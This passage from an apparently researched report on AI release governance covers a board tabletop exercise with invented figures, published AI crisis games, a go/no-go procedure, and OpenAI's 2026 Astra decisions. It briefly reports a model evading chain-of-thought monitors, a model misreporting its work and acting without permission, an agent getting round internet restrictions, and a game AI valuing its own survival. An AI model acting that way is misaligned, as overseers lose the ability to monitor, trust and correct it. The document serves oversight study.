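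| 4 | The facilitator asks for a final decision | The other six | The decision, the reasons, and who would cancel the upload |

The late result is harder to interpret than the summary implies. The observed rate is 6 per cent, or 12 successes, but with only 200 trials the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.5 to 10.2 per cent, so the true rate could be above or below the 5 per cent limit. If the true rate were exactly 5 per cent, about three in ten samples of this size would still contain 12 or more successes. A director with no earlier view of the rate should put the chance that it exceeds the limit at about four in five. Whoever wrote the rule also forgot to specify whether the limit applies to the observed rate or the true one.

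More testing cannot settle this by Friday. If the testers run 200 trials a day and keep finding a rate of 6 per cent, they will need about 1,800 trials in total, or roughly eight more days of testing, before the interval excludes 5 per cent. A seven-day halt, added to the two and a half days left, would give them just enough time. The facilitator gives the eight-day estimate only to directors who ask how long a clear answer would take.

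The junior evaluator's email tests whether bad news reaches the directors. On the eve of the Challenger launch, engineers' concerns did not reach the officials who made the final decision. If the directors ask for a check by hand, experts reread the 200 answers overnight and count 15 successes, or 7.5 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 4.6 to 12 per cent, so the evidence is more worrying than before but still inconclusive. Planners should not reveal a clear answer at this point, because a real board may never get one.

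The rival's launch tests whether directors can distinguish a release that can be reversed from one that can't. The rival hosts its model and can switch it off, so a director who argues that the danger is "already out there" has missed this difference.

With the chief executive away, the remaining six directors can split three to three. If they do nothing, the upload starts, so waiting for the chief executive amounts to a decision to publish.

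A confident board might cancel the release as soon as it sees the late result. The facilitator should let that decision stand and continue. The exercise then tests whether the board holds to its decision when the rival's launch puts pressure on it to reverse.

### The scoring sheet

The observers fill in one sheet for the whole board. The last column gives an invented result.

| What to record | How to record it | Target | Result |
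|---|---|---|---|
| Private estimates | Before anyone speaks, each director writes down the chance that the true rate is above 5%. They do it again after the discussion. | Everyone can explain their number and any change | Before: 10, 20, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 95%. After: all between 30 and 40%. |
| Time to notice the ambiguity | Minutes until somebody points out that the true rate could be above or below the limit | 10 | 26 |
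| Who knew they could stop the release | Compare the directors' first written answers with the company's rules | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Time for the doubt to spread | Minutes from the email until the whole board has heard about it | 10 | 35 |
| The rival's release | Whether anyone asks if the rival published its weights | Yes | No |
| Carrying out the stop | Whether the board can name the person who would cancel the upload | Yes | No |

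The directors' first written estimates differed so widely that they clearly disagreed about the evidence. The chair then spoke first and suggested 35 per cent, and everybody moved close to that number, which is less than half of what the data support. The observers knew about the earlier disagreement only because the estimates had been written down.

Five directors did not know that they could stop the release. Within a month, the company secretary could put this rule on the first page of every release paper. A month later, the secretary could phone each director unannounced and ask who can stop a release. An engineer could change the upload so that it starts only if two directors confirm it. A live drill would then show whether the new arrangement works.

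The sheet has no score for the final decision. Publishing on this evidence would be hard to defend, because waiting would delay the company by about a week and nobody can take the weights back. But a board can also stop for poor reasons, such as assuming that every exercise is about stopping. The observers should record the board's reasons, which they can judge without knowing what the model would have done. As with the monthly forecasts, the scores should not affect pay.

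### Exercises that people have run

Several organisations have run tabletop exercises about advanced AI, but no published account of these describes a developer's board or executives rehearsing a release they would have to approve.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions that RAND Europe, a research institute, held for senior government officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a Cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using an invented model, FlowGPT, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly supported the model's developer. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, and the government lost its leverage over the first developer.

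The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They also had to rely on the developer's account of its own model's risks. Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments need agreed triggers, independent experts who can evaluate models, and regular channels for getting information from developers. Of the published exercises, these sessions probably had the best-chosen players, since they were senior officials practising decisions that governments might face. But no player had to decide whether to release a model.

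The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation held alongside a conference in Washington. Attendees played US agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign powers, including China. They received ambiguous intelligence that an AI developer might have lost control of a system, then signs of foreign interference and a report that China might have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people at most mental work. One attendee, Peter Huang, concluded that there was "no plan, no manual" for these events and doubted that anyone could write a comprehensive one. The report does not give the number of participants or mention any who approved AI releases in their ordinary jobs. Its main conclusion, that current crisis procedures "may not be equipped" for AI, is too vague to test.

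In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu as they race to build more powerful AI. Facilitators of 43 games over four years observed that races made the simulated world less stable, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. A team that plays a whole company can learn how rivalry affects its choices, but it does not practise that company's procedure for approving a model.

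The AI Futures Project's games also deal with whole countries and companies. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes a session with about a dozen players, including a US president, the president's chief of staff and one man representing everyone who works on AI safety. Each 30-minute round covered a few months. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll made it value its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. The organisers chose players with experience in areas such as AI and national security, but Adler does not report that anyone rehearsed their own job.

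Participants in several exercises wished they had been given a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on RAND exercises about a "robot insurgency", in which players wanted a detailed response plan before the crisis, faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, and sturdier infrastructure. This agrees with Huang's remark and with the European officials' wish for agreed thresholds. All of these organisers had put participants into a crisis without a plan, so it is not very surprising that the participants asked for one. But the European officials also lost time during the exercise because they had no agreed threshold, which is better evidence for planning ahead than a wish expressed afterwards.

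### Assumptions built into the scenario

A scenario's writers decide much of what players can learn from it. In Adler's game, AI improved at the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, an AI Futures Project report that forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2027. Players could learn how they might act if progress were that fast, but not whether it will be.

Small changes to the actors in a game can reverse its result. In one version of the AI Futures Project's game, the US government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and the humans won easily by pausing development. In another version, China had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily. These are one player's impressions of two games, so chance may explain part of the difference. Still, someone who had played only one of them could leave either convinced that a pause is achievable or in despair, depending on which game it was.

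Players also bring their own assumptions. *Infinite Potential*, another RAND report (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), found that participants' advice to the US government depended on how long they thought the government had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response.

A company can limit this problem in its own exercises by having planners list the facts that would change the decision. In the 72-hour exercise, the main ones are the true rate of dangerous success, whether the rival published its weights, and how much a week's delay would cost. A supporter and an opponent of open release should review the scenario together. After the exercise, each director could name the assumption that most affected their view, to help the planners choose what to change next time.

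If stopping is always the right answer, directors learn to stop exercises, which has no downside for them, rather than to weigh evidence. The company should therefore sometimes run a version of the scenario in which going ahead is reasonable. In that version, the model might succeed at the dangerous task in only 2 of the late test's 200 trials, with an interval of about 0.3 to 3.6 per cent, and the junior evaluator's worry might turn out to be mistaken. A board that delays in both versions is probably not using the test results.

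### Whether rehearsal improves later decisions

None of these AI exercises can show that rehearsal leads to better decisions. Their organisers describe what happened and what participants took from it, but they do not track participants' later decisions or compare participants with similar people who had no exercise. FEMA's manual is a sensible guide to organising a rehearsal, but it draws on lessons from people who run exercises rather than on trials, so it is not evidence that a rehearsed board will choose better.

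Medicine has stronger evidence. In many controlled trials, trainees who practised on simulators did better than trainees with no such practice. But almost any course looks good compared with no training, and the trials mostly concern procedures that have a known correct method. They therefore support drills on stopping an upload more than they support tabletop exercises on whether to publish.

Chang and colleagues' trial of forecasting training is probably the closest controlled evidence on judgement, but it tested individuals' estimates of probability. It does not show that a rehearsal will help a board notice an ambiguous result sooner, or help a director stop a release against colleagues' wishes.

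A direct trial is possible, though not for one company alone. Researchers could randomly assign executives to a rehearsal or to the same amount of time reading about past accidents. Three months later, everyone would face a different case, and observers who did not know who had rehearsed would record whether each person noticed the ambiguity. If half of the readers noticed it and 80 per cent of those who rehearsed did, the trial would need about 40 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. No company has 80 people who approve releases, but several companies could pool their executives, or researchers could use senior managers from other industries. Testing whole boards instead of individuals would require about 80 boards.

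Until somebody runs such a trial, a company has to decide whether to hold a rehearsal on weaker evidence. A rehearsal can reveal that five of seven directors don't know they can stop a release, which is useful to know even if the exercise teaches them nothing else. At a guess, a first exercise might take three hours of the board's time and two weeks of work for two planners, which is very little compared with an irreversible mistake. Longer exercises may not be much better. One person who had played both an AI Futures game of more than six hours and a different 90-minute game thought they had learned about as much from the shorter one.

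The main danger is that directors become overconfident. A board that notices a hidden problem only half the time has a one in four chance of noticing it in both of its first two exercises, so a smooth exercise that ends in a sensible decision is weak evidence of readiness. The company could ask directors before and after the exercise how likely they think they are to catch a bad release. If their confidence rises but observers recorded that they took 26 minutes to notice the ambiguity, the facilitator should show them their estimates alongside that time.

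### Sharing planned responses beforehand

A company can rehearse its own decision and still have to guess what others will do. In the 72-hour exercise, the directors did not know whether the rival would publish its weights next, or how quickly the hosting site would remove a dangerous model. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have put most of their effort into preventing harm, and that few organisations know how others would respond if prevention failed.

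The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and overlaps. The scenarios could be widely available, but only the organisations involved would have access to the plans. Regular tabletop exercises would test the plans and help improve the scenarios.

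In the invented case, a hosting site might file a plan to remove weights within an hour of a developer's request. The directors would then know that removal offers little protection, since copies could spread within that hour. A rival might file a plan to withhold its own weights after a similar test result, which would weaken the argument that somebody else will publish anyway. Developers already publish a few such conditional plans, but not all of them are helpful. As Mengesha observes, a rule that lets a developer lower its safeguards because a competitor lacks them only relaxes a commitment.

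The experimental support for the registry is indirect. Mengesha cites games about climate change in which players stopped investing in a shared defence when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold was. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about whether others would contribute. Sharing plans might reduce that doubt, but it would not reveal where the threshold is. AI developers would still disagree about how dangerous a capability has to be before everyone should stop.

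Plans are also easy to write. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive ones they have no ability or intention to carry out, that readers might mistake filing for preparation, and that companies or officials might influence the choice of scenarios for their own benefit. The proposed incentives include easier treatment by regulators for good plans, and bonds a company would forfeit if it failed to act as promised. The bonds look more useful, because easier treatment would mainly reward companies for writing well.

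A rehearsal can help check whether a company would keep its promises. If a company has promised to delay whenever a test exceeds its limit, but its board votes to publish after such a result in the 72-hour exercise, others have little reason to rely on the promise. The company would have a strong reason to hide that vote, so an outside observer would need permission to report whether the board followed its filed plan, even if the scenario stayed secret.

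Mengesha suggests starting such a scheme within one country or among a few developers, without waiting for an international agreement. Two developers and a hosting site could begin by exchanging one-page plans for the first day after someone finds a dangerous ability in a model whose weights are already public.

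## Taking the go or no-go decision

In the 72-hour exercise, the chair spoke first and the other directors moved their estimates close to the chair's. A rehearsal can expose that mistake, but to avoid it in a real decision, everybody needs to have practised a procedure. This section proposes one. OpenAI has suggested several of the same steps for its training runs. Its 2026 decisions about GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra show how much of such a procedure outsiders can see.

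### A procedure in seven steps

1. Write the criteria before the results arrive. They state which results would stop the release, and who may change the criteria.
2. Circulate the evidence at least a day before the meeting, with a list of its gaps: what nobody tested, which results came late, and where the testers disagree.
3. Ask everyone to write down privately the chance of serious harm, the option they prefer and their main reason.
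4. Discuss the evidence, starting where the written judgements differ most.
5. Poll each role by name, with the most junior person first and the decision owner last. Anybody whose answer differs from their written one explains why.
6. Reply in writing to every objection. The reply either changes the plan or explains why the objection is wrong, and the objector notes whether it answers the point.
7. Choose between going ahead, going ahead with limits, delaying and stopping. A limited release needs a rule for widening or ending it. A delay needs a date, and a question to answer by then.

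A usable criterion for the 72-hour exercise would have been to publish the weights only if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate of dangerous successes lay below 5 per cent. The model would have passed with 2 successes in 200 trials and failed with 12, even if 12 was described as marginal in the summary.

### Research on group decisions

Some of the best support for writing criteria before seeing test results comes from research on hiring. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief, one of them streetwise and the other well educated. People tended to decide that whichever quality the man had was more important. Those who were asked to commit to their criteria before seeing the candidates did not show this bias. An executive who wants to launch could similarly decide, after a failed test, that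 the test never mattered much.

Groups also spend most of their time on facts that everyone already knows. In a 1985 experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus, groups of four students chose between three candidates for student president. When every member had all the facts, more than four in five groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers split that candidate's good points among the members, fewer than one in four groups did, although each group together still had all the facts. At an AI company, an engineer who isn't at the meeting may be the only person who knows that a test used an old version of the filter. A list of gaps lets everyone see that fact.

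There is a similar case for having people make their judgements privately. Jan Lorenz and colleagues reported in 2011 that when students saw each other's answers to factual questions, their answers became more alike and they grew more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. The median of several estimates is useful because people make different mistakes, and much of that benefit disappears once they copy each other.

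Early answers in a poll can influence later ones, for better or worse. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when one other person answered correctly. One early "no go" can therefore make it easier for others to object, while an early "go" from the chief executive makes it harder.

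Real disagreement seems to work better than assigning someone to argue the other side. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found in 2002 that groups whose members truly disagreed looked for more balanced information than groups with a devil's advocate. A company should therefore look for someone who has real doubts before it appoints a devil's advocate.

The case for the written reply rests more on common sense than on experiments. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, report that two employees emailed OpenAI's executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests. According to the employees, who spoke anonymously, the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. This did not address the objection about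 monitoring. Under step 6, the employees could have recorded that their objection was unanswered, and the decision owner would have seen the record.

Paul Nutt's studies of business decisions give some support for offering four options. Managers who considered only one option failed more often than those who compared several, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Most of the experiments used students and problems with a known answer, and none tested all seven steps together. This evidence is a good reason to adopt steps that take little effort, but it isn't enough to estimate how much safer they would make a release.

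### One objection, a majority or one executive

After the poll, somebody has to turn the answers into a decision. Suppose five people review each release. Each objects to a dangerous release 60 per cent of the time and to a safe one 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. As in the earlier example of waiting for a test, one release in twenty is dangerous, and a dangerous release causes a loss of 1,000. A needless delay causes a loss of 10, and cancelling a safe release causes a loss of 100.

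| Rule | Dangerous releases missed | Safe releases stopped | Average cost if a stop is a short delay | Average cost if a stop is a cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One objection stops the launch | 1% | 41% | 4.4 | 39.4 |
| Two objections stop it | 9% | 8% | 5.1 | 12.1 |
| Three of the five stop it | 32% | 1% | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| One executive decides alone | 40% | 10% | 21.0 | 29.5 |

With these numbers, letting one objection stop a launch is the best rule if a stop means a short delay, and the worst if it means cancellation. The one-objection rule beats the two-objection rule when a missed danger does more than about 80 times as much harm as a needless stop. If the company could recall the system and limit the loss from a missed danger to 100, requiring two objections would be better even for short delays, with an average loss of 1.2, compared with 3.9 for one objection. A majority vote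 is a poor rule for dangers that are hard to see, because most reviewers would have to see them to stop the launch.

The executive in the table ignores everyone else's judgement. An executive who reads all five written judgements before deciding could follow any of the other rules, which is a good reason to have the decision owner answer last.

The table also overstates how well the one-objection rule works, because real reviewers are not independent. They read the same report, and if that report leaves out the danger one time in five, they will miss at least 20 per cent of dangerous releases under any rule. Adding reviewers does not lower that minimum unless the new ones have seen different evidence.

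People may also become reluctant to object when a single objection stops everything. If each reviewer objected to only 30 per cent of dangerous releases and 2 per cent of safe ones, 17 per cent of dangerous releases would go ahead and 10 per cent of safe ones would be stopped. A two-objection rule that people use freely does better on both counts. Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described a subtler problem in a 1998 model of juries. A juror's vote changes a unanimous verdict only if all the others have voted to convict, so a doubtful juror may reason that the others must know something and vote with them. In a later laboratory test many people did vote this way, though wrongful convictions did not rise as the model predicted. A reviewer who thinks "everyone else said go, so I must be missing something" is making the same inference. Private written judgements help because reviewers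 commit themselves before they know what the others think.

Fear of the consequences could also stop people from speaking openly. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage others from doing so. According to The Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Even if that is true, colleagues who are unsure of it may keep quiet.

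A sensible compromise for irreversible releases is to let one objection delay the launch for a fixed time, perhaps a week, while somebody investigates and replies. Extending the delay would require a second objector or new evidence. A lone reviewer then needs only enough doubt to ask for a week's delay, which is much easier than demanding a cancellation.

### OpenAI's Astra decisions

OpenAI made at least five relevant decisions in two months. In its posts of 7 August, 1 September and 3 September, it names no decision maker except "we". Under its published rules, the advisory group would have assessed the capability and the chief executive would have approved the release, but OpenAI does not confirm in those posts that either did.

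| Date in 2026 | Decision | Evidence given | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Treat Astra as possibly Critical in cybersecurity, and pause internal work that lacks stricter controls | A few days of internal tests, and expert assessments | Who made the finding, and whether anyone disagreed |
| Announced 18 August | Pause some training for two weeks, and keep the largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and the Astra finding | Who could lift the hold |
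| 28 August | Restart the large run | New security and safety requirements in place | Who judged that the run met them |
| 1 to 3 September | Designate Astra as Critical, then release it with restricted cyber abilities | Tests of its hacking, its safeguards and its behaviour | How much remaining risk the decision maker accepted |
| Announced 28 September | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on honesty and on staying within its task | Who decided, and how far the model fell short |

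OpenAI had at least written its criteria early, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which required safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach that level is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it "cannot rule out" this level, and announced it the next day. Some of the work stopped without anyone having to prove that Astra was dangerous. NASA's managers should likewise have kept the burden of proof on those who wanted to launch Challenger.

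OpenAI adopted a similar rule for its monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), if an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This amounts to a one-objection rule, which works well here because pausing a task for an hour does little harm.

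By September the evidence about capability was strong. Astra scored 100 per cent on a test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. A decision maker should ask for this kind of second test when a model gets a perfect score.

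The evidence that the safeguards were good enough is harder to judge. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59 per cent for Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Other filters and account checks add protection, so the true figure should be lower, but a decision maker should ask for the success rate after many attempts against all the safeguards combined.

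OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read, and it sometimes evaded those monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI weighed this against other tests in which Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But a model that can hide its reasoning may also be harder to test, which would make those other results less reliable.

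On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say more about the limits of its alignment tests. The revision added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. The people who approved the release may already have known this, but under step 2 it would be in writing before the decision.

OpenAI chose a partial release of Astra, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that, as a result, some organisations cannot use the model for legitimate work on their own defences. This is a good compromise for a hosted model, because the company can widen access later if the safeguards hold.

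OpenAI's decision to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a no-go decision. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. It had improved on "laziness", or giving up too soon. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

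OpenAI gave up something by cancelling the launch a day before its annual developer conference, but this is weaker evidence about how it would handle a catastrophic risk. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the "normal course", since the model would not have been good for users. Safety and commercial interest therefore both favored cancelling. OpenAI also had less to lose because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and it hoped to reuse the same base model. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose only flaw was a danger they would never see.

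OpenAI has not disclosed how it prepared the people who made these decisions, so the decisions are not evidence that training works or that it doesn't.

### Promises to stop

Criteria written beforehand are useful only if the company keeps them. Anthropic once committed in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

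Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This can be right, as the earlier arithmetic on rival releases showed. Critics object that competition is normal in this industry, so a promise that lapses whenever a rival is close will seldom apply. The company also judges for itself whether it has a lead, when it may badly want to conclude that it doesn't.

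InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that after dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it described as unrelated to any security incident. So a company can pause without having promised to. But outsiders, including rivals deciding whether to slow down, can't rely on a pause that depends on its executives' judgment at the time.

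OpenAI has also not held firmly to its promises. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators employee-level access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the pledge. OpenAI has also been rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models reach the thresholds in it. A company knows the most about whether a threshold makes sense at that point, but it also has the most to gain from moving it.

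Companies need to correct bad rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes revision as a normal part of these policies, because developers learn more about the risks. As a simple safeguard, a company could apply a weaker rule only to models it has not yet begun testing. It could still fix its mistakes, but it couldn't weaken a limit for a model that had just failed it. The board could also require public notice, say 90 days, before any weaker rule takes effect.

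Even these rules bind a company only while its board leaves them in place. Financial commitments such as the bonds Mengesha proposed would bind it more firmly, as would a law or an agreement with rivals. Thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a joint standards body by early 2027. If that body set a common condition for pausing, each company would have less reason to fear pausing alone.

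### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI published its proposal to require safety cases for frontier training on 28 September, the day it announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. The proposal includes several of the steps above. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, sets out the process:

1. The training team writes the safety case, covering the model's alignment, its containment and live monitoring.
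2. Another team member writes a dissent that looks for holes and assesses the risk independently, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. If somebody later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all the affected runs takes effect at once.

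With the numbers used earlier, three people with a veto would miss 6 per cent of dangerous runs and stop 27 per cent of safe ones. Thezvi would like more veto points, including the board and technical staff. Adding two more people with vetoes would cut the share of dangerous runs missed to 1 per cent but raise the share of safe runs stopped to 41 per cent. This may be worth it for a training run, since a stop usually just delays the run.

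The three leaders may not be independent. In July, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice-president of research, with Jain reporting to her as interim head of safety systems. If Glaese and Jain hold two of the vetoes, Jain would sometimes have to block a run that Glaese supports. OpenAI made the change so that safety staff would influence launch decisions earlier and more directly. The board could keep that advantage and still protect the veto by having a say in whether the head of safety keeps the job.

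The written dissent is also weaker if the team assigns somebody to write it, because it is then closer to a devil's advocate's argument than to real disagreement. The company could first ask everyone on the project who has the most serious doubts, and let that person write it.

Nobody yet knows how to make a safety case for advanced AI fully convincing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses what still had to happen before safety cases could substantially inform decisions. Two years later, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and accepts that new abilities make them harder to write for AI than for aircraft or reactors. An unconvincing document can therefore satisfy a requirement to have a safety case, unless the people with vetoes are willing to reject it.

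A safety case for training a model also does not settle whether to release it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deployment "in a given context", and a sealed training environment is very different from a million users' computers. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

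OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September, after an agent got round its internet restrictions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, three days after the proposal, once OpenAI had cut off internet access and used its own agents to attack the new defences. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had separately found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. It is unclear whether anyone wrote a dissent before the restart, or whether the three leaders reviewed a complete case.

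By November OpenAI had extended the idea beyond training. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to outside users. The review before internal use fills an important gap, but OpenAI says only that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. It would be better to require this consultation for steps that nobody can reverse.

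OpenAI went further at the start of December. InfoCom reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, want developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. They leave open who would enforce this. The levels would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist concedes is hard to compare between laboratories. For the first level, the main test they propose is whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI released Astra in September knowing that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so a useful first exercise would be to write down that test and check whether Astra would have passed it.

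## Reviewing decisions afterwards

A board that has followed the seven steps for a go or no-go decision will have a file of its criteria, private estimates, objections and replies, which the company can use months later to check how well the board decided. One way to do this is an after-action review, a structured discussion of what people expected, what happened, why, and what to change. The US Army developed it in the 1970s for training exercises, and hospitals and fire services have since adopted it.

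### The review step by step

An AI developer could review a release like this:

1. Before the release, set dates for the review, such as 30 days and six months afterwards. Hold it even if nothing has gone wrong, and hold it at once if something has.
2. Appoint a leader who had no part in the decision and does not work for anyone who did.
3. Give the decision file to a reviewer who does not know how the release turned out, and ask whether the evidence justified the choice.
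4. Build a timeline of the warning signs. For each one, record who saw it, whom they told, and what that person did.
5. Compare events with the written criteria and estimates. Everyone involved writes down what surprised them before the discussion starts.
6. For each surprise, keep asking why until the answer is something the company can change. "The engineer ignored the alert" is not enough if the engineer gets 400 alerts a day.
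7. Agree on a few changes. Give each an owner, a deadline and a test of whether it works.
8. Run those tests at the next review date, and tell the people who raised the problem what came of it.

Step 3 is difficult when the whole industry knows what happened. The reviewer could come from another field, or receive several files at once, including some for releases that never took place. When a company has cancelled a release, reviewers have little to assess except the reasoning, though the company can still learn something by testing the shelved model in isolation.

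People are unlikely to describe their own mistakes in a meeting that could get them fired, so the company should handle penalties separately.

### Evidence on debriefing

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support debriefing. Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 people. Debriefs improved performance by 0.67 standard deviations, which would put the average person who had one ahead of about three-quarters of people who had none. The benefit was similar for individuals and teams, and for simulations and real work. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) included 61 studies, with 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a slightly larger improvement of 0.79 standard deviations.

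These are large effects for a fairly short discussion. But many of the studies followed people who repeated a similar task soon afterwards, such as soldiers on exercises or medical staff in simulators, and who could see whether they had improved. An executive may wait months for the next major release, which will involve a different model. The two analyses also probably share many studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Neither can show that people approve rare, irreversible actions more wisely after a review. The evidence is strongest for reviewing rehearsals and shutdown drills, which a company can repeat within weeks.

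### Judging a decision by its result

In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published five experiments on how people judge other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. Students rated the doctor's decision more highly when they read that the man survived than when they read that he died, although the doctor knew the same facts in both versions. Students who were asked said that the outcome should not affect their ratings, but it did. This effect is called outcome bias, and a company that judges decisions this way will promote lucky risk-takers and lose some careful people who were unlucky.

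Memory makes the problem worse. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students how likely various outcomes were. When the students later recalled their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities they had given to events they believed had happened. After a release goes wrong, a director who gave a 10 per cent chance of trouble may honestly remember having said 40. The only reliable check is the director's written estimate from before the release, kept in a file that nobody can edit.

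### Four kinds of case

Suppose several developers make 100 release decisions between them. The evidence justifies release in 80 cases, and 5 per cent of those releases go wrong anyway. The evidence does not justify release in the other 20 cases, and 20 per cent of those releases go wrong.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | 76 releases. The model passed its tests comfortably and no harm followed. Keep the procedure, and find out which parts of it helped. | 4 releases. The model passed its tests comfortably, but users found an attack that nobody had known about. Add the attack to the tests, and do not blame the people who decided. |
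| Unsound decision | 16 releases. The board went ahead despite an unclear test and no harm followed. Treat this as a near miss, and change the procedure. | 4 releases. The board went ahead despite an unclear test and somebody misused the model. Limit the harm, and change the procedure. |

If the developers reviewed only the eight releases with bad results, half of the decisions they examined would be sound, so a developer that blamed whoever was in charge would be wrong half the time. The developers would also find only 4 of the 20 unsound decisions. The other 16 would be mistaken for good decisions, and the people who made them would probably decide the same way again.

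The result is still some evidence of whether the decision was sound. In this example, learning that a release went badly raises the chance that the decision was unsound from 20 to 50 per cent, which is a good reason to investigate harder. But a reviewer who has the decision file can check the reasoning directly instead of guessing at it from the result.

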